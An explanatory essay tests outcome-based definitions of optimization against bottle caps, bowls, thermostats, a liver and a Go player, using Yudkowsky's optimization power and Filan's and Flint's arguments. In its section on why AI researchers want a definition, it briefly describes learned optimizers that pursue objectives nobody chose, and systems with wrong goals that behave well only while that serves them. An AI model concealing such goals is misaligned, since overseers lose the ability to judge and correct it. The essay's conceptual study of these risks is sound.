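# Bottle caps, bowls and thermostats as counterexamples to outcome-based definitions of optimization

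## The three systems and the definitions they test

In artificial intelligence research, "optimizer" is often used loosely to mean a thing that steers events towards a particular outcome. A chess program steers a game towards a win, and a builder steers bricks and timber towards a house. Under one natural definition, anything that reliably brings about an outcome is optimizing for it. A cap keeps water in a bottle, a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom, and a thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature. All three produce these outcomes very reliably, so they meet the definition. Yet most people would not say that the cap or the ball is optimizing anything, and they disagree about the thermostat.

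AI researchers used the bottle cap as a counterexample to the idea that an optimizer is anything that makes an outcome much more likely than it would otherwise have been. Philosophers had already run into the same problem when trying to define goal-directed behaviour. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that their attempted definitions covered a marble in a bowl, although nobody thinks the marble has a goal.

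### How the three systems work

A screw cap is a rigid disc with a thread and a soft liner. When someone tightens it, the liner presses against the rim and closes the bottle's only opening. Water that sloshes against the cap falls back, and vapour stays in the space above the water until it condenses. Once in place, the cap does not move, draw energy or respond to anything. It confines the water already inside but does not bring back any that has spilled.

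Gravity and the sloping wall push the ball towards the centre of the bowl, and it rolls through the lowest point and up the far side. Friction takes a little energy from each pass, so the swings shrink until the ball comes to rest at the bottom. The ball ends up there from any starting point on the wall, even if a finger pushes it aside on the way, although nothing in the bowl detects its position.

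Unlike the cap and the ball, a thermostat registers the temperature. In the traditional design, a strip of two metals joined face to face bends as the temperature changes, because one metal expands more than the other. The bending opens or closes an electrical contact. With the dial at 20 °C, the contact might close when the room cools to 19.5 °C, which starts the heater, and open at 20.5 °C, which stops it. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a measured departure from a set value causes an action that reduces the departure. The heat comes from a supply of fuel or electricity, and the cap and the ball have no such supply. Because the heater is controlled by the temperature at the strip, a lamp next to the strip will keep the heater off while the rest of the room goes cold.

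### The basic terms, with the ball as the example

The *configuration space* is the set of all states a system can be in under a given description. If the description records only where the ball is, the configuration space is the inner surface of the bowl. If it also records speed and direction, the space is much larger, because a ball at any one spot can be moving in many ways.

The *target set* contains the states that the system tends towards or is kept in. For the ball, this could be the single lowest point or a small circle around it. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in the target set. For a ball released at rest, the basin is the whole inside of the bowl. If the ball can start out moving, the basin depends on its motion as well as its position, because a hard enough flick sends it over the rim. A ball that starts with too little combined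 potential and kinetic energy to reach the rim cannot leave, so every such state lies in the basin.

A *perturbation* is a change to a system or its surroundings caused from outside, such as a push on the ball or a knock to the table.

The *baseline* is an assumption about what would happen, or how likely each outcome would be, without the supposed optimizer. Suppose that the bowl, seen from above, has a radius of 10 cm and the target set is a circle of radius 1 cm at its centre. If the baseline is that the ball is equally likely to rest anywhere within the bowl's outline, it has a one in 100 chance of landing in the target set. If the baseline is instead that there is no bowl and the ball is equally likely to stop anywhere on a round table with a radius of one metre, the chance falls to one in 10,000. The factor by which the bowl seems to raise the chance is therefore a hundred times larger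 with the second baseline, even though the bowl is the same.

The three objects threaten *outcome-based definitions*, under which whether something optimizes depends only on the outcomes it produces, in actual or altered conditions, and not on how it works inside. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page by a research group that studies the theory of agents, gives a one-line example in which optimization steers the future into a smaller region of the state space (another name for the configuration space). Read literally, that includes the ball, which ends in one patch of the bowl from any of a hundred starting patches. Dovetail offers the line as a gloss and adds that agents differ from a ball rolling into a valley because agents are "trying" to make the change. A large part of the problem is whether anyone can define "trying" in terms of outcomes.

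The definition includes the words "in altered conditions" because actual outcomes provide too little evidence. Watching a ball lie at the bottom of a bowl all day doesn't show that it would return if pushed. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's actual behavior fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. The obvious remedy is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. An outcome-based definition may therefore use facts about what would happen in other conditions, and most of the serious candidates do.

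A *structural definition* determines whether a system is an optimizer from its parts and the process they carry out. The best-known one in AI safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap contains no such search, so it is not an optimizer under this definition.

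### Why AI researchers want a definition

Hubinger and colleagues had the practical worry that a trained neural network may run an optimization process of its own, with an objective that nobody chose. A network's behaviour comes from a training procedure rather than from code that developers write line by line. The procedure is itself an optimizer, which adjusts the network's many internal numbers until its outputs score well. The finished network may also be an optimizer, or it may be a collection of rules of thumb that happened to score well. In their toy case, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

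Running an agent in a maze is a harmless way to find out which objective it learned. Running a far more capable system could itself do damage, so researchers would like to know beforehand whether a network optimizes and for what. This is one reason to examine the network's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which combines behavioural tests with an analysis of what a model represents internally, gives another: a system with the wrong goals could behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals. Failure is also ambiguous, since an agent that never reaches a goal may lack the ability rather than the aim.

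A definition that ignores mechanism also has an advantage. *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to Hubinger and colleagues, points out that a system can steer powerfully without searching through options. A guided missile, for example, may compute its course from fixed formulas. A trained system of this sort could be severely misaligned, and an outcome-based definition would include it, while a definition tied to search would not.

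Researchers have not settled on either kind of definition. *Defining optimization*, another Dovetail page, states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and a reply to the forum question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls the matter an open research question. The Dovetail page also distinguishes defining optimization from detecting it. A correct definition may still give no workable method for checking whether a particular network optimizes, let alone for checking before anyone runs it.

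### What a successful definition has to do

An outcome-based definition succeeds if it meets four requirements:

1. It excludes the cap and the ball.
2. It includes clear cases, such as a chess program or a person building a house.
3. Its verdicts do not hang on an arbitrary threshold or an arbitrary choice of variables.
4. It uses no facts about inner workings.

It is hard to define optimization in a way that excludes the bottle cap and the ball in the bowl but still includes the builder. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a definition could simply exclude everything or include everything.

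Philosophers often require a theory to fit the clear cases. Tugby's *Teleology*, a short book on goals and functions, calls this extensional adequacy: a theory of function should at least roughly preserve the way people ordinarily apply the concept. Ordinary judgement can be wrong, though, and some researchers overrule it. *Defining optimization* accepts that a simple system which settles into a resting state is an optimizer, but a boring one, and treats agents as the interesting case. This makes the concept very broad, since pendulums, puddles and cooling cups of tea also settle. The same page lists the bottle cap as a difficult case and would not call it an optimizer. Someone who counts a ball settling in a bowl as an optimizer therefore still needs a definition that excludes the cap.

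The ban on arbitrary choices stops a definition from being adjusted to give the right answers. Suppose a definition required a basin of attraction at least a thousand times the size of the target set. With a target circle of radius 1 cm, a bowl of radius 10 cm would fail, with an area ratio of 100 to 1, and a bowl of radius 40 cm would pass, at 1,600 to 1, although the difference in size is no reason to call only the larger bowl an optimizer. Shrinking the circle to a radius of 1 mm would make the smaller bowl pass too, at 10,000 to 1.

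In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can avoid such choices. They argue that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, which variables they use, and what they accept as a meaningful goal and a meaningful adaptation. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that one can always credit the cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

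A definition that involves choices can still withstand the argument of Abel and colleagues if its proponents justify those choices without appealing to the verdict they want, and if equally natural choices lead to the same verdict.

The thermostat is missing from the four requirements because informed people disagree about it. Tugby counts the thermostats in his home as arguably goal-directed. *Selection vs Control* places thermostats well above bottle caps, which have no meaningful sensors or actuators, and suggests that things become agent-like somewhere before they begin to search. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, but think that most people would not, because a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives. Their scheme sorts systems into three classes by how they process information and allows agency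 only in the third, where the rules for transforming input change with the system's activity. Thermostats appear in both of the lower classes. Classic on/off thermostats are among the examples of the lowest class, and "bang-bang" thermostats are among those of the middle one, although they also just switch between on and off.

Much of this disagreement is about agency or goal-directedness, and optimization may be the broader concept. Dovetail treats agents as one special type of optimizing process, so a thermostat could optimize without being an agent. Whether a definition counts the thermostat as an optimizer is therefore not a mark against it either way. The reason the thermostat does or doesn't qualify is more informative, because it shows which differences between the thermostat and the ball the definition can detect.

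### Outcome facts and structural facts

The ban on facts about inner workings needs a clear line between two sorts of evidence. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made an early attempt to draw one in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They contrasted a "behavioristic" method, which examines an object's output and how that output relates to its input, with a "functional" method, which examines the object's structure and internal organization. They defined output as any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that modifies the object in any way.

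That definition of input is too broad to separate inputs from changes to the system's internal structure. A hammer blow that shatters the bowl would count as input, because it is an outside event that modifies the object. But the blow shows that the ball's return depends on the bowl being intact, which no push on the ball could show. Bedau therefore treats shattering the bowl, or slicing off its sides, as a change to the system's internal structure.

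Whether a change reveals outcome facts or structural facts depends on what it alters, regardless of its source. Pushing the ball up the wall of the bowl, tipping the bottle over or opening a window in winter alters the state of the system or its surroundings but leaves every part as it was. An observer could do the same to a sealed box and record what follows, and those records are outcome facts. Drilling a hole in the cap, slicing a side off the bowl or cutting the wire to the heater alters a part. A definition relies on structural facts if it uses the results of such alterations or an inspection of the parts.

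Anyone who applies an outcome-based definition has to say in advance where the system ends, because it is sometimes unclear whether a whole system or only part of it has been removed. If the supposed optimizer is the bottle cap alone, taking it off removes the whole system, and we can compare the bottle with and without the cap even if we don't know how the cap works. But if the supposed optimizer is the capped bottle, taking off the cap removes only a part.

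The thermostat's dial is harder to classify. A person can turn it without opening the case, as if it were part of the surroundings, but turning it changes the set temperature on which the whole control loop depends. The room then settles at a new temperature, an outcome that an observer could record without knowing how the thermostat works. In a system with no labelled dial, though, finding the small change that has this effect usually requires examining the parts.

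## Comparing the outcome with and without the system

One definition of optimization says that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random instead. The AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan argued against this definition in a 2018 post, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and counted two published definitions as versions of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measures how improbable such a good outcome would have been without the optimizer, which is the idea behind optimization power. The other comes from Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, which uses Bayes' theorem to infer what an agent in a simulated physical world wants.

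### The test applied to the three systems and a builder

To run the test, an observer picks an outcome, estimates how likely it is with the system in place, and compares that with a baseline. Under the definition, the baseline can be how likely the outcome is without the system, or with the system's parts arranged at random. The probabilities below are invented.

| System | Outcome | System in place | System absent | Parts scrambled |
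|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Nearly all the water is still in the bottle after a month in a rucksack | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bowl | A ball comes to rest within 1 cm of a chosen spot on a table | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Thermostat | The room stays between 19 °C and 21 °C throughout a winter's day | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Builder | A house that matches the plans stands on the site after a year | 0.90 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

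The second row treats the bowl as the system, because without the ball there would be nothing to come to rest.

All four pass. If the effect size is the difference between the first two probabilities, the cap (0.98) scores higher than the builder (0.90). Using their ratio instead gives the builder a much higher score, but no cut-off would sort the cases correctly on that measure either, because a chess program playing a weak beginner might win only ten times as often as random moves would, which is well below the cap's ratio of 99.

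The two baselines can also give different results. Suppose the outcome is that the pipes in a house do not freeze. Without a thermostat, the heater stays off and the pipes freeze, so the thermostat makes a large difference. But a thermostat with scrambled parts might leave the heater permanently on, which protects the pipes just as well. Compared with that baseline, the working thermostat makes no difference.

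Neither baseline requires knowing an object's inner workings, because even swapping the cap for a shapeless lump of the same plastic replaces one whole object with another. Filan also mentions a cap with a hole in it, which is a structural comparison. The test is therefore an outcome-based definition, and it fails the first requirement because it counts both the cap and the bowl as optimizers.

Filan sees the cap as just a rigid object, designed by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay in. The example came from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in a conversation with Filan, and a later note on the post gives Demski between half and all of the credit.

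Filan did not find the bottle cap an especially compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky could answer that it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer, so the cap isn't an optimizer. This answer made Filan uncomfortable, because a system that pursues a goal imperfectly, in ways that anyone could predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimizer. But he still wanted a second example that the answer would not apply to.

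### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's example is his own liver. It is a complicated organ with no short physical description, and without it he would die and stop earning. Suppose its owner saves £500 a month. After a year the bank balance is £6,000 higher than if the liver had failed on the first day, so under the test the liver optimizes the balance. Requiring the system to do nearly as well as possible would not help. Filan points out that, with the rest of the body working as it does, it is hard to imagine anything a liver could do that would make its owner much richer.

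It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing a bank balance. Filan finds it more accurate to say that it detoxifies substances, synthesizes proteins and makes chemicals needed for digestion. The liver's link with income can be explained without such a goal. Evolution, which is roughly an optimization process for reproduction, produced the liver, and the abilities that help people reproduce also help them earn money. The liver also loosely optimizes some aspects of digestion, and people need to digest food to work.

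The liver and the bottle cap show different faults in the test. The test classifies the cap as an optimizer, though it doesn't seem to be one. Someone could agree that the liver optimizes something, such as blood chemistry, and still object that the test identifies the wrong quantity. The test would also identify many others, because the liver keeps its owner alive and so increases the number of letters the owner writes and the rent the landlord collects. That is a serious fault for anyone who wants to know what an AI system is optimizing for, as well as whether it is optimizing.

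### Tracing the outcome back to a designer

One commenter on Filan's post pointed out that significant optimizers produced both the cap and the liver, and proposed keeping the test but changing its conclusion. If a quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, the commenter would conclude that the system is *downstream* from an optimizer of that quantity, meaning that an optimizer somewhere in the system's history is responsible. The cap can therefore pass the test without optimizing anything itself, because its designer was an optimizer.

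This fits the cap well but fits the ball badly, because the maker of a bowl may only have wanted something to hold soup, and a stone that rolls into a natural hollow has no designer. Filan replied that there would be no Holiday Inn hotels without the Earth's crust, or without the natural selection that produced human beings. Under the amended test, both are downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, and the liver is downstream from an optimizer of its owner's income. Filan thought these results were plainly wrong.

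The next suggestion was to add causal order, since nothing can be causally downstream from an optimizer that came into existence later. This resolves the hotel example, because the Earth's crust is far older than any hotelier, but it only partly resolves the liver example. The liver grew before its owner wanted money, but the owner's wages have since bought the food and medicine that keep it working, so today's liver is causally downstream from someone trying to earn money. The commenter expected that further conditions would be necessary.

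A more basic difficulty is that checking the causal order requires already knowing which things in a system's past were optimizers, which the definition was supposed to settle. Even knowing the history would not show whether the product is an optimizer. The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* distinguishes things that predict how to achieve an outcome from things that selection has shaped to achieve it. A flower that evolved alongside its pollinators, for example, attracts them reliably without intending to. Trained neural networks are the most practical case of this problem. Each was produced by an optimizer, its training procedure, so the amended test gives the same answer for a network that runs its own optimization process and for one that follows rules of thumb.

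### Separating direct effects from indirect ones

Another commenter pointed out that the liver affects income only by keeping its owner healthy. In statistical terms, health *mediates* the effect. If a machine kept the owner equally healthy whatever the liver did, changes in the liver would no longer change the owner's bank balance. The commenter concluded that the liver is better thought of as a health optimizer.

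Applying the rule without limit goes too far, because it implies that everything optimizes only its own immediate physical effects. The liver affects health through the chemistry of the blood, and affects that chemistry through reactions in its own cells, so it would be an optimizer of those reactions. Likewise, a builder would be an optimizer of hand movements, since they affect the house only by moving their hands.

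The commenter saw this and proposed a penalty for complexity, so that a short description such as "health" can beat a long list of chemical reactions. But how short a description is depends on who gives it. The commenter granted that a medical scientist might find an account in terms of detoxification quite simple, and better than "health optimizer". The liver's objective would then vary with the observer's education. Abel and colleagues would expect this, since they hold that such judgements always depend on the observer's choices, but it is more of a problem for a definition meant to avoid arbitrary choices.

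The mediation rule still counts the bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle by blocking the neck, so the rule only changes the cap's objective from keeping the water in to keeping the neck blocked.

Filan saw some hope in the related idea of natural subgoals. For example, digestion is a step towards staying alive, which is a step towards earning money. Strictly speaking, though, a subgoal is a feature of a computation, in which a program pursues one thing for the sake of another. Filan therefore thought that working out the idea might lead to a more computational definition of optimization, which would be a structural one.

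### Whether the question has an answer

All these replies assume that someone can say which object is the optimizer. Alex Flint rejects this assumption in *The ground of optimization*. He defines an optimizing system as a whole system that tends towards a small target set of states from many starting states, despite perturbations. A person earning money, together with the economy around them, is one example. Flint argues that there need not be an answer to whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of locomotion".

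The orbit is a better comparison than the fuel pump. A planet and a star pull on each other, and neither is "the orbiter". But a mechanic can sensibly answer the question about the fuel pump by saying that the pump supplies fuel and the engine turns it into motion. Removing either one stops the car, so the with-and-without test gives the same result for both, and the mechanic can distinguish them only by knowing what each part does. Flint's example may therefore show that answering the question requires structural facts, rather than that it has no answer.

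Flint accepts that some systems divide neatly into an optimizer and a thing being optimized, as when a robot moves a vase. A tree does not divide in this way. Flint says natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it does not drive the tree's growth now. The same point counts against the designer reply, which also places the optimizer in the past.

Giving up the question is a problem for AI safety. A researcher who examines a neural network wants to know about the network itself, more than about the optimizing system it forms with its users and the data centre. Flint's cases suggest that the researcher may sometimes get an answer, as with the robot, and sometimes not, as with the tree. The removal test cannot show which case applies, because both the robot and its battery pass it.

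### A Go player with a stronger substitute

Besides including things that aren't optimizers, the test can exclude a clear optimizer, as Filan later explained in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted a thought experiment from moral philosophy in the style of Harry Frankfurt. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice still seems responsible for shooting Bob, even though she could not have avoided it.

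In Filan's version, someone is playing the board game Go well. The player imagines the results of various moves and picks those that make winning more likely. Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, is standing unnoticed behind them. If the first player vanishes or starts to make terrible moves, Shin will take over.

If the player has a 70% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance, removing the player raises the chance of victory by 29 percentage points. Scrambling the player has the same effect, because random moves would also bring Shin in. The player is searching for winning moves and finding them, but under the test the player is not optimizing for victory and might even be optimizing for defeat. Filan notes that other definitions handle this case, and thinks Flint's is probably one of them.

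The test measures how much difference an object makes in its particular surroundings, so a good substitute can reduce that difference to zero without changing the object. Some bottles, for example, have a foil seal under the cap. While the foil is intact, taking off the cap makes almost no difference to the water, so the cap passes the test only once the foil is broken. Similarly, if a room has two thermostats and either can run the heater alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as an optimizer.

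To fix this, the baseline could leave out Shin as well as the player, but the observer would then have to know that Shin is a substitute rather than a spectator or a piece of furniture. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, describes a similar problem with the baseline for Yudkowsky's measure, using the example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but is confident of arriving. To measure how well the friend steers, the visitor needs a baseline in which the friend turns at random. The visitor doesn't expect random turns, so constructing this baseline means forgetting the friend's purpose while keeping every other belief about the city. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would need an "agency detector". If so, an observer can use the comparison to confirm that a known agent is effective, but not to find agents.

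A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post reviewing proposed measures, goes further and calls finding the right default "the entire problem". The post allows the default to be either what happens if nobody acts or what happens after some standard action. Shin defeats the first default, and also the second if the standard action is a bad move.

### Judging goals by the agent's own beliefs

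A commenter on Filan's Go example was not sure that it succeeds. If the player wanted their side to win by any means, then failing to hand over to Shin was a mistake, and the player deserves the lower score that the test gives. But the player optimized well if the goal was to win unaided or to have fun. The commenter recognized the danger of reinterpreting the goal in this way, since any behaviour is perfect if the goal is to do exactly that. The usual remedy is to credit a system only with goals that have a simple description, an approach that the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has put into mathematical form.

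Simplicity doesn't solve the whole problem, because the player doesn't know that Shin is there. In the commenter's starker example, a woman, also called Alice, has lived her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses the button regularly. Comparing the world with and without her would suggest that she wants to destroy paintings, which is a simple goal.

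The commenter proposes judging Alice by what she could expect from the button, averaged over all the situations she might have been in with the same evidence. This requires a prior, an assignment of probabilities to those situations before any evidence comes in. An observer who uses one prior for every agent will see agents with different priors as merely foolish. The observer could instead extract each agent's own prior, but the commenter thinks this leads directly to *ontology identification*, the unsolved problem of working out which concepts and beliefs a system uses to represent the world.

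This reply requires the system to have beliefs and the observer to find out what they are. Behaviour can supply some of the evidence. If someone showed Alice the ruined paintings and she stopped pressing, that would count strongly against a wish to destroy them. Telling the Go player about Shin would reveal whether they cared about winning unaided. Both experiments work because people know roughly how other people take in information. With an unfamiliar machine, the observer would first have to discover what it treats as evidence.

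The thermostat is a small example of the difficulty. If a lamp warms its metal strip, it lets the room go cold. Judged by the room's temperature, it is failing, or even optimizing for cold, although it is responding to the temperature at the strip as it always does. To call this a mistake about the room's temperature, an observer has to know that the strip is there and what it responds to. The reply would also exclude the cap and the bowl on the basis of their internals, since they contain nothing that could serve as a belief.

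Filan suspected in 2018 that a better theory would have to refer to the internal details of the algorithm a system runs. His example was gradient ascent, which he can tell is an optimization algorithm because each step adjusts a solution in a direction that slightly improves its score. He also wanted a definition that people could apply without running the system.

In a later review, Filan still endorsed the post and described the view behind it as the belief that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought its main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoids the counterexamples, ideally one that would let people inspect a controller and determine whether it optimizes. As far as he knew, nobody had produced one. He thought the post had not started a fruitful public conversation, and that any value it had came from changing how other people thought about optimization.

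## Measuring how small the target is

The cap and the builder both pass the removal test, but a finished house seems a far smaller target than a full bottle. There are countless ways to arrange bricks and timber, and hardly any of them make a house. A definition could therefore require an optimizer to hit a target below a certain size. The best-known way to measure target size is optimization power, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008.

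### The formula

In *Optimization* (2008), an essay that happens to share its title with the Dovetail page, Yudkowsky gives a calculation with four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and give each one a weight. If there are finitely many, each can simply count as one.
2. Rank the outcomes from worst to best by the preferences of the supposed optimizer.
3. Add up the weights of all outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total weight.
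4. Take minus the base-two logarithm of this share. The result is a number of bits.

Optimization power = −log₂ (weight of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ weight of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

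Mathematicians call an assignment of weights a *measure*. If the weights add up to one, they can serve as probabilities, and the share is then the chance of doing at least this well under the baseline. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a fuller account from October 2008, Yudkowsky treats the weights as the probability of each outcome without optimization.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add the scores of independent results. If two such results have chances of 1/4 and 1/8, the chance of both is 1/32, and their scores of 2 bits and 3 bits add to 5 bits.

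The obvious way to turn the measure into a definition that excludes trivial systems is to require a minimum score in bits. This definition would be outcome-based, since none of the four steps requires looking inside the system. Yudkowsky did not propose a minimum score. He would call something an optimization process only if it reached the same goal from various starting points and could not be described better without mentioning the goal.

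### Scores for the cap, the ball and the thermostat

The figures below are illustrations, with sizes chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Result | Baseline | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the water is in a 1-litre bottle | Each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in a 30 m³ room | 1 in 30,000 for each molecule | 15 bits per molecule, about 5 × 10²⁶ in all |
| All the water is in a 1-litre bottle | The bottle has an even chance of spilling | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
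| A ball rests within 1 mm of the centre of a bowl | It is equally likely to rest anywhere within a radius of 10 cm | 1 in 10,000 | 13 bits |
| A ball rests within 1 micrometre of the centre | As above | 1 in 10 billion | 33 bits |
| One reading of a room's temperature falls in a 1-degree band | The temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a 40-degree range | 1 in 40 | 5 bits |
| 24 hourly readings all fall in the band | As above, with each reading independent | 1 in 40²⁴ | 128 bits |
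| A one-in-a-million choice | All the options are equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits |

If the only possible outcomes are "spilled" and "not spilled", and they are equally likely, a bottle cap can score at most 1 bit. If the baseline is instead scattered molecules, and the position of every molecule counts as a separate result, each molecule contributes 15 bits. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores about 5 × 10²⁶ bits. A threshold of 20 bits would therefore exclude the cap under the first baseline and include it under the second.

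The ball's score depends on how close to the centre it stops and how finely the observer measures this. A ball at the exact centre would have an infinite score, though friction usually holds a real ball slightly off centre. Polishing the bowl would bring the ball closer and raise its score, but nobody would say this made the bowl an optimizer.

The score depends as much on the weights as on the resolution. The table gives equal weight to equal areas of the bowl. If an observer instead gave equal weight to equal distances from the centre, 1 mm out of 100 mm would be a share of one in 100, and the score would fall from 13 bits to 6.6. Adding the ball's speed to the description raises the score. Suppose the baseline allows any velocity across the bowl of up to one metre per second, and the ball is moving at less than one millimetre per second. That is a one-in-a-million result, so it adds 20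 bits.

The thermostat's score depends heavily on the number of readings. Reading the temperature every minute instead of every hour would raise the day's score from 128 bits to about 7,700. This calculation assumes the readings are independent, which is unrealistic because a room at 12 °C at noon will still be close to 12 °C a minute later. If the baseline temperature stayed constant all day, 24 good readings would be as likely as one, and the score would be 5 bits.

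Someone could fix all these choices and then find a threshold that gives the right verdicts. But the ban on arbitrary choices requires a reason other than the verdicts for using hours rather than minutes, or areas rather than distances.

Whoever measures optimization must also choose how to rank the outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin flipped 30 times. Each sequence of heads and tails has a one in 2³⁰ chance, so the coin scores 30 bits if the ranking puts the observed sequence first. Yudkowsky therefore credits a system with preferences only if describing them shortens the description of what happens. This rules out the coin, because specifying a random sequence of 30 flips takes as many bits as it saves, but it does not rule out the cap, because "the water stays in the bottle" is a short description.

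Choosing the ranking that gives a system the highest score doesn't work either. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) suggested doing this across every possible goal, but saw that it would tend to give everything the goal of making sure that the laws of physics hold, at which everything succeeds perfectly.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the measure in a comment on Yudkowsky's September essay. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or misleading structure. Legg was discussing search problems, but the ball in the bowl is a physical example of the smooth slope.

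Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave a mathematical version in which the task is to find the point closest to the centre of a space. Making the space larger or adding dimensions doesn't make the task harder, because moving towards the centre always works, but it does raise the score. Landing within a hundredth of the radius from the centre scores 13 bits in two dimensions and 664 bits in 100 dimensions.

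Yudkowsky replied that the effort of solving a problem differs from the optimization power exerted in solving it. Once programmers had built Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, they could win any number of games by pressing a button. This took them no effort, but the computer still had to steer each game to a win. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he argued that if a mechanical solution meant that no optimization was taking place, then playing checkers would absurdly need no optimization power, since a program could already play it perfectly.

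This is a good defence of the measure, but it undermines the threshold. If effort and cleverness are irrelevant to the score, so is the fact that the ball merely rolls downhill, and its 13 bits are as legitimate as Deep Blue's wins.

Yudkowsky also discussed changing the weights. People who have lost their keys look first in the most likely or easiest places, and one could give those places more weight. If the weights for the ball took account of the slope, nearly all the weight would be at the bottom of the bowl, and the ball would score close to zero. But if the weights for Deep Blue took account of its program, nearly all the weight would be on wins, and Deep Blue would score close to zero too. To exclude the ball and keep Deep Blue, the observer has to take account of the slope but not the program when setting the weights. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who replaces equal weights with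 better-chosen ones brings their own intelligence into the problem.

A commenter on Armstrong's post compared two tasks that can have the same score. The first is to find the number that gives a certain total when added to another number, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find values that make a logical formula true, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. If the answer to each task is a string of 64 binary digits and only one string is correct, a machine that solves either task scores 64 bits. A pocket calculator doing subtraction would then get the same score as a machine that could solve any such formula, and a threshold high enough to exclude the calculator would also exclude the second machine.

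Yudkowsky would separate them by intelligence, which he proposed to measure by dividing optimization power by the resources used. This would not exclude the cap, because it uses no energy or computing time once someone has screwed it on, so calculating its score would mean dividing by zero. He also describes intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Requiring optimizers to work across many domains would exclude the cap, which only closes bottles, but it would also exclude Deep Blue, which only plays chess.

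### A realistic physical baseline

The most promising repair is to use a realistic baseline. Nobody expects the water in an open bottle to spread evenly through the room, so 5 × 10²⁶ bits may only show that the observer chose a poor measure. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reproduces a wiki summary that says to calculate how improbable it is that the process's goals would be fulfilled without the process. An observer could do this with ordinary physics and ordinary descriptions, such as whether nearly all the water is still in the bottle.

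The repair does best with the invented probabilities from the removal test. The cap and the thermostat, each with a baseline of 1%, score 6.6 bits, the bowl scores 13, and the builder scores far higher. A threshold of 20 bits therefore classifies all four correctly.

It fails on the chess program playing a weak beginner, which scores only 3.3 bits for a win if random moves would win one game in ten. Counting ten games together would put the program over the threshold, at 33 bits, but ten capped bottles in separate rucksacks would then pass too, at 66 bits.

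Changing the bottle's position has a far larger effect, even with the same cap and the same standard of realism. Suppose an uncapped bottle stands on a quiet shelf and has a 99.9% chance of keeping its water for an hour. Putting a cap on it is worth about a thousandth of a bit. Now suppose someone holds the bottle upside down, a metre above the floor. Without the cap, the water pours out unless the random motion of its molecules happens to hold it up, which is extraordinarily unlikely. In statistical mechanics, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, and a litre of water a metre up has about 10 joules more energy than it would on the floor. By this rough estimate, the cap is worth more than 10²¹ bits at room temperature.

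By the same calculation, a builder who raises 100 tonnes of brick by an average of three metres scores about 10²⁷ bits, far more than the bottle cap. But a rock ledge that keeps a 100-tonne boulder three metres above the ground scores just as much, because under the realistic baseline, the score for anything that holds things up mainly measures weight and height.

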